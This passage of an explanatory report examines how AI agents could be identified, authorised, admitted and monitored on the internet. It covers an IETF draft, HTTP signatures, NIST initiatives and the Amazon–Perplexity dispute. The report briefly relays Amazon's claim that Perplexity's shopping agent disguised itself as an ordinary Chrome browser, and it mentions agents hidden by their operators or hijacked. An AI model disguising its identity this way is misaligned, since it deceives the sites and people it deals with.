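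Part of Raskar and colleagues' case against today's internet is weak. They calculate that renting an older-style internet address for each of a trillion agents would cost about $400 billion a month, and that a separate route to each would overwhelm the internet's routers, which keep track of about a million routes. But the world's 7.2 billion smartphones don't each have a route either, because networks announce whole blocks of addresses at once. Agents at one cloud company could share its addresses in the same way. Raskar and colleagues reasonably object that the host would then control the agents' names, see all their interactions and be able to slow them down under rules it doesn't disclose. A new addressing system would reduce the host's power only if agents could easily change hosts.

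The need for speed is also uncertain. The paper acknowledges that nobody has measured how quickly agents must find one another, and a 50-millisecond lookup would add little to a step that takes several seconds. Delay matters more when somebody withdraws permission. An agent that acts every 3.75 seconds can take 960 more actions if the withdrawal takes an hour to spread, but only 16 if it takes a minute. The upgrade would therefore bring most of the benefit. Where 16 actions are too many, as with a bank account, the gateway in front of the resource can refuse the agent immediately, without waiting for the withdrawal to reach the rest of the internet.

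The estimate of 12 to 18 months for the upgrade looks optimistic because it includes a global rollout of IPv6, the newer and much larger set of internet addresses. IPv6 carried about 44% of traffic in May 2025 and is still far from universal 18 months later.

### An Internet-Draft that rejects a separate internet

Park and Siddique (2026), in *Architectural Requirements for Supporting AI Agents on the Internet*, argue for upgrading the existing internet rather than building a separate one for agents. They would add new mechanisms only where existing ones demonstrably fall short. They also reject a single protocol for all agents and dependence on a single global register of agents.

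The document is an Internet-Draft, a working paper for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit one. This one is dated 28 August 2026 and expires on 1 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. People from Samsung and the confidential computing company Opaque wrote it as an informational document, so even publication by the IETF would not make it an internet standard. No company has to follow its requirements, though many of them use the word "must". The draft is useful because it carefully sets out what a network would have to do for agents.

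**Identifying agents and owners.** A service can check a digital key without learning which agent is using it, who runs that agent or whom it acts for. Park and Siddique keep these identities separate. In the hospital's case, the laboratory might need to know which running copy of the agent sent the order, whether the hospital operates it and which doctor authorised the work. A valid key still wouldn't prove that the agent was behaving as the doctor intended.

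**Finding services.** DNS could also list agents and what they can do. Because anyone can claim to be an accredited laboratory, the draft requires listings to distinguish an owner's claims from verifiable ones. Finding a service must not count as permission to use it.

**Routing.** Today's internet can carry agents' messages, but a firewall may drop the connection if an agent works on a request for minutes without sending anything. If the hospital agent then repeats its order, the patient could have the same blood test twice. Park and Siddique therefore want each task to have an identifier that survives a lost connection, so the agent can ask about the original order before sending another.

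**Granting access.** An agent may pass part of its authority to a helper. If *A₀* is the set of actions that a doctor permits and each later agent in the chain receives a set *A₁*, *A₂* and so on, the draft's rule amounts to:

*A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ …*

No agent can pass on more permissions than it received. If the doctor allows an agent to order lithium tests for twenty patients, the agent might let a helper order them for five of those patients, but the helper could never order a thyroid test.

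Cancelling the doctor's permission should also cancel or limit the access the helpers received. What should happen to work already under way is less obvious. If the laboratory has already drawn a patient's blood, stopping the analysis may be worse than finishing it. The draft requires each protocol to set separate rules for tasks that are proposed, accepted, under way and complete. It also advises against one global kill switch, which would be an attractive target.

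**Recording actions.** The record should link each action to the agent, the accountable person or organisation, the permission and the policy in force at the time. A tamper-resistant record can still contain a false order that was recorded accurately. Park and Siddique also say that accountability should not require anyone to hand over an agent's private reasoning. The hospital could still monitor its own agent's reasoning, but the laboratory would have to judge that agent by its actions.

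Most of these functions already have some technical basis, but agreeing on how they should work is harder. Park and Siddique found that other drafts on agents cover identity, delegation and discovery but don't necessarily share a model of any of them. They ask the IETF to coordinate the work before incompatible systems spread.

### Telling agents from people

A global network for agents would keep them off the ordinary internet only if websites could recognise them there. An agent that works through its user's browser may have that person's IP address, account and saved login. It can also write an ordinary program to visit the site in its place. A site that tries to detect agents from their behaviour will miss some agents and block some people. Suppose agents make 50,000 of a site's million visits, and its detector catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 2% of visits by people. The site would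 block 45,000 visits by agents and 19,000 by people, and miss 5,000 visits by agents.

A private network largely avoids this problem because its operator can treat everything that leaves an agent's sandbox as the agent's traffic, including requests from programs the agent has written. The operator doesn't need to know what kind of software sent each request.

On the open web, an agent can instead identify itself with a signature. Its operator publishes a public key, and the agent uses the matching private key to sign parts of each request, such as the site's address and the time. The site looks up the public key and checks the signature, which a visitor without the private key can't forge. The IETF published the underlying method, HTTP Message Signatures, in 2024, and one of its working groups is adapting it for bots and agents under the name Web Bot Auth. Park and Siddique also consider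 signatures a suitable basis for identifying agents.

Several large companies had adopted the method by the end of 2025. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent signed its requests, and Cloudflare, Akamai and Amazon Web Services, which handle traffic for many websites, could check such signatures. That makes signing practical for a large part of the web, but adoption by these companies doesn't show what share of agents sign. Agents that people run on their own computers may have no reason to sign.

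Signatures help a site recognise cooperative agents, but an unsigned visitor could be a person, an ordinary program or an agent whose operator wants to hide it. Sites could demand proof that a visitor is human, but a person could lend the proof to an agent, and people without it would lose access. Sites would do better to offer signed agents more, such as higher limits or permission to make purchases, and to protect risky actions with checks that apply to every visitor.

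### Official work on agent identity and security

In January 2026, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information on securing AI agents. In February, NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support industry standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

Another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, published a concept paper the same month on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents. It proposed a demonstration of how organisations could use existing identity standards to identify agents, limit their access and trace their actions to a responsible person. It mostly concerned agents inside organisations, where a common method would be useful soonest. Singapore's government published a governance framework for agents in January, which recommends limiting their access in advance and keeping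 people accountable for them.

This work is voluntary guidance. It could make a hospital and a laboratory much easier to connect by giving them a common way to describe an agent's identity and permissions. It doesn't create a body that admits agents to a network, and NIST has no general power to make a company accept another company's agent.

### Who decides which agents get in?

Admission involves several decisions that different people should make. The hospital's security staff can decide whether an agent may run, but whoever is responsible for patient records should decide which records it may read. The laboratory decides which hospitals may order tests. A shared network's operator would also have to approve new enclaves, and a careless approval could expose every member, because agents would tend to trust a service the operator had let in.

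Strict admission improves security because an operator can demand a named owner, a recent security test, an attestation of the agent's software and a promise to report incidents, and can expel members who break the rules. Meeting these demands costs money, which puts small firms at a disadvantage. If approval costs $50,000 a year, that is 5% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million, but 0.005% for one that takes in $1 billion. A network could reduce this disadvantage by asking less of agents that can do little harm. An agent that only reads public timetables shouldn't need the same audit as one that moves money.

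Whoever controls admission to a network can also exclude participants, and governments will use that power for purposes besides security once enough business depends on the network. In 2022, for example, the European Union had several Russian banks removed from SWIFT after the invasion of Ukraine. Countries that expect to be excluded in this way would be reluctant to join a global agent network under another country's control, and might well build their own.

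Platforms can have commercial reasons to exclude agents. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI search company Perplexity over Comet, a web browser whose agent can shop for its user. Amazon said the agent entered customers' accounts without Amazon's permission and disguised itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that the agent acted for customers who had authorised it, and accused Amazon of bullying a competitor. In March 2026, a federal judge in San Francisco granted Amazon a preliminary order barring Comet's agent from customers' accounts, finding that the customers' permission probably did not replace Amazon's. An appeals court put the order on hold later that month. Neither ruling settled whether a customer's permission is enough.

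Both companies have a point. A hijacked shopping agent could spend a customer's money, and Amazon would have to deal with the complaints. But Amazon also earns money from advertisements that an agent may ignore, and it offers its own shopping assistants. Signed identification would meet Amazon's objection to disguised agents, but it would also let Amazon block Perplexity's agent by name. The presumption of access in *Towards an Agent-First Web* would protect Perplexity but give sites less control over risky visitors. It would be fairer to test whether a platform holds its own agents and its rivals' to the same published security requirements. If Perplexity's agent met them and Amazon still refused it, a competition authority would have good reason to ask Amazon to explain the refusal.

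Controlling admission also makes surveillance easier. A network that identifies every agent and records every request could reveal that someone's agent had looked for a divorce lawyer, a small flat and a new bank account. Microsoft's network controls can log agents' activity for audit and threat detection, and a company may reasonably want such a log for its own agents. The log would be far more sensitive if one operator kept it for the whole public. Encrypting the messages would help only partly. Park and Siddique warn that a person's activities can still be linked through the timing and destinations of the messages.

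One recommendation is to give an agent a different identifier for each service where possible, so that a lawyer and a bank, for example, can't easily compare records. But this also makes abuse harder to trace across services. As a compromise, the organisation that issues the identifiers could keep a record of which ones belong to the same agent and reveal it only for a documented investigation. That organisation would need close supervision, because its record could be used to link the agent's activity across services, which the separate identifiers were meant to prevent.

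No arrangement removes the conflict between keeping dangerous agents out and keeping the network open, but some are clearly better. An operator should be able to suspend an agent within seconds when it appears to be spreading harmful instructions. Permanent exclusion can wait until the operator has given written reasons and the agent's owner has had an appeal heard by someone who isn't a competitor. Requiring reasons and an appeal would be excessive for a hospital's private network, since an excluded supplier can sell to other hospitals, but it becomes necessary when a network is so widely used that exclusion could put a company out of business.
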